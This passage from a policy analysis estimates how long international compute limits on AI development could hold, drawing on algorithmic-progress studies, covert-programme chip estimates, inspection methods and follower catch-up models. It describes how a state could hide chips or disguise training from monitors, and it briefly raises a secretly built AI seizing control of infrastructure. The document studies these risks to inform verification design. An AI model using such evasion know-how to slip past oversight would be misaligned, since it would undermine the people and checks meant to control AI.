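| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Better enforcement adds less time when methods improve quickly. Cutting a group's chips to a tenth adds about two years to its wait at the threefold rate, but less than seven months at the sixtyfold rate. The wait is also shorter if the group adds chips. If its compute doubled and methods improved threefold every year, a thousandfold gap would close in 3.9 years.

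Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, so *f* is a guess. The formula also assumes that the group knows the best methods and that these methods help small training runs as much as large ones.

### Where the rates come from

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and his colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Amodei's guess in 2025 was similar, about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

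The threefold figure is often used but very uncertain. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The statistical model also assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a member of the original team accepts that this assumption is false and reports a critic's argument that growth might be as much as nine times slower.

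Epoch AI later estimated that better methods add about as much to frontier capability each year as a sixfold increase in compute would. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models, to estimate what compute contributes when methods stay the same. Ten times more compute added about 0.39 points, and better methods added about 0.30 points a year at the frontier, which gives the sixfold estimate.

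The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to calculate it. Llama 2 gives a fourfold gain in efficiency a year and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. At a factor of 1, algorithms would not improve and the limit would keep working indefinitely, while at 50 they would close a thousandfold gap in compute in 1.8 years.

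On this scale, frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year in total. By a rough calculation from the central estimate, they would still improve at a little over half that speed if governments froze the size of training runs but let research continue.

Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, found much faster progress in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher estimated how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach each of several benchmark scores had fallen. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the scores Scher trusted most was 57-fold, rounded to 60.

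Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter argued that this spread made the method unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had made later progress look too fast. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold, while the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Newer models may still look better than they are because developers train them for the benchmarks. Some also use more compute on each answer, which isn't counted as training compute. Scher's overall estimate is twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

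The lowest rate in the table comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained new models, combining open training recipes and public collections of text from different years between 2019 and 2025. The compute needed for a given score fell 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data reduced it twelvefold and better model designs 3.7-fold. The rate for frontier AI is probably higher, because their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP and they left out the companies' private methods, AI-generated training data and the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains.

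The guess in the Epoch AI post is that algorithmic progress is about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year. At tenfold a year, a thousandfold gap would last three years, but the interval allows for anything from under two years to ten.

### Copying a capability and reaching a new one

Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help the leading developers reach capabilities that nobody has yet. Epoch AI's sixfold figure is closer to a measure of frontier progress, because Ho and colleagues looked at improvement among the most capable models and tried to exclude models trained with help from a larger one.

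Followers can catch up faster because they already know the capability is possible and can copy some of the methods. They can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's performance with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can't by itself take anyone past the best existing system.

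If governments stopped development before anyone had built a dangerous system, as the MIRI draft intends, there would be no such system to copy, so the frontier rate would determine how long the compute limit kept working. Catch-up would still matter for risks such as the misuse of existing AI to make biological weapons, because it would make today's best models cheaper to reproduce.

Under Plan A, the catch-up rate would apply to the expert-level AI that companies had built before the pause. If it were still twentyfold a year, a group with a thousandth of the original compute could train its own version in about 2.3 years, less than halfway through the five-year pause. A secret group could then use that AI to work on the remaining steps to superintelligence without the planned safeguards. Plan A aims to keep algorithmic progress much slower than this, though open research makes that harder.

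### Whether a cap would slow research

All these rates come from years when the leading developers' compute was growing. An agreement would change that, and researchers need compute to test their ideas.

The experiments behind algorithmic improvements often need very little compute. Peter Barnett, another contributor to the MIRI draft, catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips.

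The transformer's inventors, for example, used eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's, and their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. The MIRI draft's limits on training and chips would have allowed this work without permission, so only the draft's separate research rules could have stopped it.

It also matters whether a cap limits total operations or the number of chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to test, often because researchers only had to show that the same calculation could run more efficiently. But some of these required many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, so a limit on the number of chips might have prevented it even though a limit on total operations would not have.

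Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations may have needed more compute than they appear to have. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, though half of them could account for much more or much less than half the improvement.

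Caps on compute might have more effect in future, because algorithmic innovations are requiring more of it. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and those that require substantial compute will typically use 10²⁴ FLOP.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give another reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow. The threefold rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they tested past innovations on small models and added published estimates for some others, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the difference seems to come from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones: the move to transformers from an older design called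 the LSTM, and a better balance between model size and training data. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as the target performance rose.

If so, much of what looked like steady invention came from using a few ideas with increasing compute, and freezing compute would stop that part of the progress. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's rate. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would take more than sixteen years to close.

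But this may be too hopeful for a large secret project. If a dangerous system needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, a thousandth of that is 10²³ FLOP, far more than these small experiments used. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the total gain at about a tenth of that scale was already more than 3,000-fold. That extrapolation is uncertain, since it extends their results by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI adds that recent models have improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

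In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested individual techniques on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two changes to how models process text made the smaller model less efficient and the larger one only slightly less efficient. A combination of three other techniques cut the training needed 3.5-fold on the smaller model and 1.8-fold on the larger. They conclude that hardware limits would slow progress without stopping it, and that the biggest gains tend to need more compute. Slower but continuing progress seems the most likely effect of a cap, but nobody has measured how large the slowdown would be.

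### Restricting research as well

The strongest reason to restrict research is that many useful ideas can be tested on hardware too small for inspectors to track. Restrictions would help even if they only slowed progress. If they reduced the rate of algorithmic improvement from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold, a thousandfold gap would last 12.6 years instead of 6.3.

Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors could also find evidence of banned research by checking legal, monitored training runs for unapproved techniques, although a secret project could avoid detection this way by never using its discoveries in a monitored data centre.

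A ban on algorithmic research might fail to stop the work that would most undermine a cap on compute, which is the search for methods that need less of it. Barnett expects researchers with little compute to look for such methods, and small groups of researchers would be hard to find. A ban also can't remove methods that are already public.

Training data would be especially hard to control. If much of the recent improvement came from choosing better training text, a ban would have to cover work that can look like ordinary filtering and cleaning of documents. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's comment that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by testing different collections of text. An agreement that let people keep using capable AI might therefore leave them able to improve the data too.

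Plan A's open research would also let governments see how quickly the compute needed for a given capability was falling. If all such research were illegal, the people who continued it would hide their results, and governments might not know how much longer the limits would work.

### Sudden gains and different kinds of AI

Most algorithmic progress may come in a few large steps, which an average rate doesn't show. *Algorithmic progress in language models* equates the transformer's sevenfold gain with nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about 77-fold at the scale of training common in 2017, which would equal about four years.

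Suppose, as an invented example, that small improvements cut the necessary compute 1.5-fold a year, and that each year there is also a 10% chance of a discovery that cuts it fiftyfold. The long-run average is about 2.2-fold a year, so a smooth forecast would say that a thousandfold gap between the limit and the necessary compute lasts 8.7 years. But the gap has a 15% chance of closing within seven years, a 65% chance of closing within ten, and about a 17% chance of lasting seventeen. Governments that had seen only slow progress might think they had plenty of time left just before a discovery removed most of it.

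Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting faster AI progress from benchmark results. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of cases where the pace hadn't changed. The method could help governments monitor public models, but it wouldn't reveal discoveries kept within a secret project.

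A new approach to AI could make the formula useless. Scher and colleagues think that alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, would probably need far less compute. Their draft would let governments extend the research restrictions to such approaches if they began to look dangerous, but officials would first have to recognise them.

### Lowering the limits over time

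Governments could instead keep tightening the limits as methods improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would have to lower the MIRI draft's training cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within 4.2 years. The cap would then equal the threshold below which the draft initially lets developers train without permission.

The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, to a single H100 after about two and a half years. The draft's slower schedule allows two years to register clusters of 16. By then, fewer than two chips could do what 16 could do at the start.

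If algorithms improved only 1.57-fold a year, the limit would fall to one chip in about six years. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable even if it is. Lowering the limits can therefore keep an agreement working for a few more years, but a halt lasting decades would also need algorithmic progress to stay slow.

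### Results that would change the forecasts

The most encouraging result for Plan A would be if Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were repeated at large scale and found the same pattern. Companies could then make progress with methods that only worked well in huge data centres, and a small secret project would gain much less from copying them. Evidence that catch-up progress stays near twentyfold a year as AI approaches expert level would shorten the estimate of how long a slowdown could last, because a long pause would give small groups time to reproduce what the companies had built.

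MIRI's longer halt depends more on whether research that uses little compute can keep producing large gains. Researchers could test this by repeating Barnett's count with each innovation weighted by how much compute it saved. If most of the savings came from innovations that took a lot of compute to develop, caps on chips would slow progress considerably and the halt could last longer. If most came from innovations that took little compute, the halt's duration would depend mainly on how well governments could enforce the research ban.

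Estimates of one to three years are less sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. If they improve threefold or sixfold a year, a group with a thousandth of the necessary compute would need more than three years to catch up. Such a group would threaten Amodei's extra year or two only at the fastest rate in the table. A rival with a tenth of the necessary compute could be a problem much sooner, since it would catch up in about two years even at the threefold rate.

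Faster algorithmic progress would support Dodge and Hochberg's claim that a treaty can't contain AI by capping its inputs. It would also weaken the export controls they prefer. Barnett thinks such controls are already unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries, which probably have enough chips for it. And as training takes less compute, those countries can do more with the chips they have.

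## How large a covert programme could be, and how soon it would matter

How long a chip limit holds back a secret state programme depends on how many chips the state can hide and how quickly its researchers can advance with them. The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects is the most detailed attempt to estimate both. In *Plan A*, its list of suggestions for further work, the group says its members had different intuitions about the subject and remain very uncertain.

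### How many chips could stay hidden

The supplement assumes that a competent Chinese effort starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies well. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Plan A* estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% interval) of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. One author puts the median at roughly 0.5% and thinks a secret American project could hide about as much, though the group has studied that case less closely.

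In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the median of 0.5% would be a million. The scenario's secret Chinese project is smaller, at about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25%. Astral Codex Ten's figure is that investigators would trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave three million H100e unaccounted for. Alexander treats that as the most China could hide, and it is a bad case rather than the expected one, since it is three times the median.

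Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute and more than the secret project in the scenario has. Most buyers presumably wanted the chips for ordinary business, but the estimate shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can move without appearing in the seller's records.

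Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling doesn't show that as many chips could disappear under a deal. China had no duty to help enforce American export controls, whereas Plan A would place American and Chinese inspectors in the chip factories. Indictments and press investigations alone revealed smuggled chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, about 45% of Epoch AI's median estimate, so a government trying to hide a programme would need to be more careful than the smugglers were.

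### How investigators would look for them

Chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that governments can withhold them from a violator, though existing export controls make this a contested subject. Detection also matters before an agreement is signed, because the agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out.

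Investigators would begin by using sales and factory records to compare the number of chips made with the number they could locate. Some older chips would be missing for innocent reasons, because owners resell, scrap and lose equipment. A government could hide its diverted chips among these.

Inspectors would then check a random sample of the declared chips to confirm that they were where the records placed them. If a government had secretly removed 0.5% of the chips at a site, a check of 1,000 serial numbers would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one missing. But this only works for declared chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, so the remaining 1% would be harder to find.

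Electricity use could help reveal undeclared sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so a secret project might need only a few hundred megawatts. That much demand is hard to hide at one site but easier to miss if it is spread across many.

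Training across many sites is becoming more practical. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained on about twenty groups of chips that exchanged compressed updates only occasionally. It reportedly performs about as well as a leading open model from 2023. A frontier model would need far more computing power, and nobody has shown publicly how much efficiency developers would lose by training one this way. Each extra site also needs staff, maintenance and network connections, which gives investigators more to find.

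The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100e unmonitored. A government would need more than 31,000 such clusters to assemble 500,000 H100e, so a secret project would more likely use larger, undeclared sites.

A government could also misuse declared chips by training models on them while claiming to answer customers' questions. To prevent this, monitoring equipment could limit how much data moves between racks of chips, since ordinary training requires much more of this traffic than answering questions does. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. If they reran one job in a thousand, a government that disguised 3,000 training jobs would have a 5% chance of having none of them checked.

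These methods aren't ready. In an early test of regularly wiping chips' memory, which is meant to stop training progress from accumulating, engineers took about a day to clear a single rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. But the monitoring doesn't have to be perfect. If 0.1% of the world's compute is already hidden, slowing secret training on declared chips by more than a factor of a thousand has little benefit, because the hidden chips would by then be doing most of the secret work.

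Spies, intercepted messages and whistleblowers might reveal a project that left no trace in the records. Suppose, for illustration, that records, inspections, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers each have a 5% chance of exposing a project every year. If the chances are independent, the project has a 77% chance of staying hidden for one year and an 8% chance of staying hidden for ten. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government with excellent security would be better at evading all five.

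### How fast a hidden programme would advance

A programme can stay secret for years and still achieve little if it has too few chips. *Plan A* estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make AI's rapid self-improvement about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. It attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now.

The table extends this guess to larger cuts. It shows how many years a hidden project would need to do what the leading developer could do in one year at full speed. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e go to AI research, split among several companies. The table therefore gives figures for a leader with all 100 million and for one with an assumed 20 million.

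| Hidden H100e | Share of world compute | Years needed if the leader has 20 million | Years needed if the leader has 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 36 | 126 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 18 | 62 |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 10 | 36 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 4 | 15 |

These rough calculations apply the tenfold estimate well beyond the range it was made for. If the hidden project has 500,000 H100e and the leader has 20 million, the group's interval gives a range of 7 to 28 years. The calculations also assume that the hidden project gets no help from outside research and neither adds nor loses chips.

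A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that Plan A stops the race about a year before it would have produced superintelligence, which makes one year a useful comparison. The reader was baffled that the scenario's secret Chinese project needs until about 2043 to match top human experts and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. A co-author replied that the project has only a tiny fraction of a normal project's compute. Fourteen years is quick by the rule in the table, perhaps because the project can read everyone else's published research.

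The group's figures don't fully agree. By the same rule, a project with three million H100e would be about four times as fast as one with 500,000. Yet Alexander estimates that the larger project would need somewhat more than a decade to win a decisive advantage, not much less than the fourteen years the smaller one would need to reach superintelligence. The estimates may assume different amounts of outside help, or Alexander may have in mind an advantage that requires more than superintelligence.

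Another reader, in the discussion of *Plan A*, worried that even the median project could do far more than the group expects. This reader takes the median to be 1.5 million H100e and notes that, by one estimate, the human brain performs about as many operations per second as a single H100, or fewer. If so, the hidden chips could in principle run more than a million human-level minds. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to build an AI that uses chips as efficiently as the brain may use its neurons. But if a secret project found a way, the times in the table would no longer apply.

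### What the project could learn from others

The more a secret project can take from legal developers, the less its shortage of chips matters. The table shows how one of Plan A's authors estimated that 38%, 24% or 7% of all progress would leak, depending on the secrecy rules. The calculation gives equal weight to progress from better algorithms and data and to progress from training compute. A project can copy the first kind from published research and get the second by stealing a model's weights, which contain the results of the training.

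| Secrecy rules | Share of algorithms and data that leaks | Share of weights that leaks | Share of total progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their research | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Auditors see everything and release a selection | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Auditors release almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The column for algorithms and data in the author's table is headed "defended", but the totals add up only if it shows the share that leaks. For open research, half of 67% plus half of 10% gives the stated 38%, allowing for rounding. If the heading were correct, 43% would leak under the strictest rules, more than under the others.

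The equal weighting is the author's own estimate for Plan A, so the real leak could be larger or smaller. The leak would rise to about 56% if better algorithms and data supplied 80% of progress under open research, and fall to about 21% if they supplied 20%. The leak is smaller when less progress comes from algorithms and data, which is why the authors prefer progress through more chips.

Protecting the weights matters even more. If a secret project stole all of them under open research, the leak would rise from 38% to about 84%. From 2035, legal companies in the scenario have AI as good as top human experts, which at full speed would be two months from superintelligence. By the rule in the table, a project with 500,000 H100e that stole this AI would need about three to ten years to make those two months of progress. A theft in 2035 could therefore produce superintelligence as early as 2038,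 two years before the planned end of the slowdown.

*Plan A* lists how to prevent such theft among its open questions. Its scenario assumes that by January 2030 governments are confident enough in their security to resume training. If they aren't, the group says, they could stay paused until they are, but the plan needs them to agree eventually on whether theft is possible. The group also wants better estimates of how much a covert project could gain by training its own model on the outputs of legal ones.

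Secrecy rules would hold back smaller states, companies and criminals more than the governments that signed the deal. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to ban the publication of AI research and have American and Chinese officials oversee each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient new method, and each could use it without the other knowing.

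### Secret weapons programmes of the past

Several governments have hidden large weapons programmes in breach of treaties they had joined. The table gives the approximate time until outsiders had good evidence.

| Programme | Time hidden | How outsiders got good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years (1975–1989) | A senior scientist defected |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | 10 years (1981–1991) | Inspectors searched the country after its defeat in the Gulf War |
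| Iranian uranium enrichment | 17 years (1985–2002) | An exiled opposition group named a secret site |
| Syrian nuclear reactor | 6 years (2001–2007) | Israeli intelligence found it and an air strike destroyed it |

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the breach in 1992.

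Whistleblowers therefore exposed the programme, but very slowly. According to a former deputy head, its main civilian organisation employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. If 30,000 people worked there for fourteen years, there was one decisive defection in about 420,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have only about a 3% chance of such a defection in fourteen years. This estimate rests on a single case, from a country that made it very hard to leave, and AI researchers with experience abroad might find it easier to contact a foreign government.

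The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, so the Soviet case is a poor guide to an agreement with thousands of inspectors. Iraq is a closer comparison, because international inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s. They failed to discover the weapons programme, partly because they had little power to look elsewhere. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would likewise need the power to investigate suspected undeclared data centres, as well as count chips in declared ones.

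The four programmes stayed hidden for an average of about twelve years. If a secret AI project faced the same risk of exposure every year, it would have about a 30% chance of staying hidden for the fourteen years the scenario's project needs. Four cases are far too few for a precise rate, and the list omits programmes that were never discovered, which makes concealment look harder than it was. On the other hand, none of these countries faced a rival that made finding such a programme a top priority.

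A programme can also continue after it is exposed. Iran kept enriching uranium for years after its programme became public, despite negotiations and sanctions. A government that discovers a secret AI project must still persuade others that the evidence is good and act within the response window.

### Wear, growth and the size of the legal sector

A hidden stock of chips would shrink as chips failed. A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion suggested that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, which would badly damage a project that couldn't replace them. If half of the remaining chips failed every five years, 500,000 would shrink to 125,000 in a decade, and over fourteen years the project would get less than half the computing time of a full stock. A government could run its chips more gently to make them last longer, but they would do less work each year. Many of the chips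 smuggled before 2026 would already be worn when a deal began in 2029.

Another commenter expected hidden compute to decline for social reasons as well. New leaders might disagree with the covert project, staff might reveal it, and owners might be tempted to sell their chips to a government that paid to collect and destroy them. Foreign intelligence agencies would also have more time to look for it.

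If the world's stock started at 200 million H100e and grew fourfold a year, as in Plan A, it would exceed 200 billion after five years. A hidden stock of 1 million H100e would fall from 0.5% of the total to about 0.0005%. Factories could reverse this decline if some of their output escaped monitoring, because even a small share of a much larger total would make a large programme.

A covert project's importance also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the companies operating legally would have far more compute and very capable AI. Under a near-total halt, the same project might be the most advanced in the world. He imagines it improving its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold between 2030 and 2040, while negotiations over how to restart development drag on. By then it would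 be a few years from automating AI research.

Under the MIRI draft, a secret project with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips could, by training continuously for a year, complete a run about 3,000 times the legal limit. The project would have fewer new ideas to copy because of the ban on AI research, but it would face no competition from stronger legal AI.

A critic of Plan A in the AI Futures Project discussion drew the opposite conclusion. Under a halt, a government with a smarter AI would still have to build robots, drones and more chips before it could dominate anyone, and other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, those robots and data centres would already exist, so a secretly developed AI might take control of some of them. This argument is weaker if an AI can gain a decisive advantage with software alone, for instance through cyberattacks.

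### Whether a government would try

The same critic thought that governments frightened enough to agree to a halt wouldn't want a secret project. If one tried anyway, the critic thought espionage had an over 70% chance of uncovering it and expected an attack to follow. A second commenter replied that fear of AI would lead governments to agree on a lower ceiling, but each could still gain power by secretly going a little above it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they could gain by cheating.

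The Soviet case supports the second commenter, although biological weapons threatened their owner much less than a misaligned superintelligence would. Some Soviet scientists also believed that the United States was still running its own secret programme, which it had ended. A government that wrongly believes a rival has a covert AI project might start its own as insurance.

One of Plan A's authors puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal, or coming close enough to force its end, at about 20% in the first ten years, or about 2.2% a year. He says the estimate takes everything into account, including the possibility that neither government attempts a significant project. For example, if there were a 40% chance that at least one government would try, the risk once a project had started would be 50%.

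The 20% figure is high for projects that typically finish only after 2040. Some of it may come from projects that have more chips than the median or use stolen weights, and some from governments that abandon the deal because they fear a rival is about to succeed. The author doesn't say how much each contributes.

He considers political breakdown the bigger danger because he accepts his colleague's estimate that it has about a 50% chance of happening over the same period. If the two risks were independent, the deal would have about a 40% chance of avoiding both for ten years. He estimates that a breakdown would turn out better than a successful covert project, but only by a factor of about 1.3, which is too small to make the covert project the greater concern overall.

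The risk might fall later in the decade if AI helped with detection. In the scenario, lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing private data make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. An author in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that reliable lie detectors will be invented once AI matches top human experts. Without them, the group is less sure, but still thinks investigators would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100e. A government would also have to let foreign inspectors question the officials who would know about such a project.

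## How soon states outside the agreement would catch up

A state that never signed the agreement could openly build data centres, hire researchers and train larger models while the members held back. Unless the members were willing to fall behind, their slowdown could last only until that state caught up.

### The simplest case

Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead of a follower and both advance at the same pace. The leader then slows to a fraction *p* of that pace. Each month the follower makes a full month of progress and the leader makes only *p*, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *p*. The follower catches up after

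*t* = *L* / (1 − *p*) months

A state that is six months behind and advances at the leader's old pace would catch up in 6 months if the leader stops, 12 months if the leader continues at half that pace, and 30 months if the leader continues at 80% of it.

The 30-month slowdown sets the leader back as much as the six-month stop. After 30 months at 80% pace, the leader has done 24 months' worth of work and is six months behind its old schedule. It can choose how to spread out the slowdown, but its total delay by the time the follower draws level will equal its original lead.

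A real follower would take longer to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The table uses the simpler version of Gan's model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. It covers leaders that slow down without stopping and a follower that starts six months behind.

| Share of the follower's progress that came from the leader | Leader stops | Leader at half pace | Leader at 80% pace |
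|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 40% | 8 months | 24 months | Never, but the gap shrinks to 3 months |
| 80% | 12 months | Never, but the gap shrinks to about 2 months | Never, but the gap shrinks to 4.5 months |

A state outside the agreement can catch up only if its research is faster than the leader's slowed research. A forecast that it will never catch up therefore holds only as long as its research doesn't speed up, and more chips would speed it up.

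### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models that companies keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of China's lag.

On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026, compared with Epoch's earlier estimate of three months. The gap in 2026 was about 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A developer 8 points behind that improved only as fast as OpenAI did between those two models would need about eight months to close the gap.

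The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026. It judged the model about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results suggested two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that weren't public, so developers couldn't easily prepare a model for them. The post *how far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would bring Epoch AI's four months close to CAISI's eight. CAISI also thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed to an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

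Lags also differ between skills. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI warns that its results don't show how far behind the models are in other capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks for the newer GLM-5.3.

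Some widely reported results made the gap look much smaller. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten one of Anthropic's best models in Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* relayed a comparison of scores on a single benchmark. A 3% gap can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores on that benchmark rise.

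By late November China's lag seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it could reach nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to chips and American companies had made their models harder to distil.

None of these measurements covers a state's best unreleased system. According to China AI Dispatch's *the silicon curtain*, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some not yet released. American companies hold models back too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. If the real gap is about four to nine months, then by the simplest formula China would take 8 to 18 months to catch up with a United States that continues at half pace.

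### How many chips China has

Model scores measure where a follower is now, but how fast it could advance without the leader's help depends heavily on its chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of world AI compute at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It counts 1,079,000 H100e in the United States and 231,000 in China in October 2025. The Chinese total must be far too low, since Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies about 2 million by the end of that year. The figures come from a list of known AI supercomputers, which leaves out many chips. The shares may be closer to the truth than the totals, but they are uncertain for the same reason.

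Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rentals made up about a fifth of their compute in November 2026, and about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s, of their compute suitable for training the most advanced models. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected rentals to reach a quarter of China's total compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

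China's own chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 50 quadrillion and has twice the memory. Production has also been small. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an Nvidia H100, together they would have provided only a sixth of the compute that Chinese companies now rent for frontier work.

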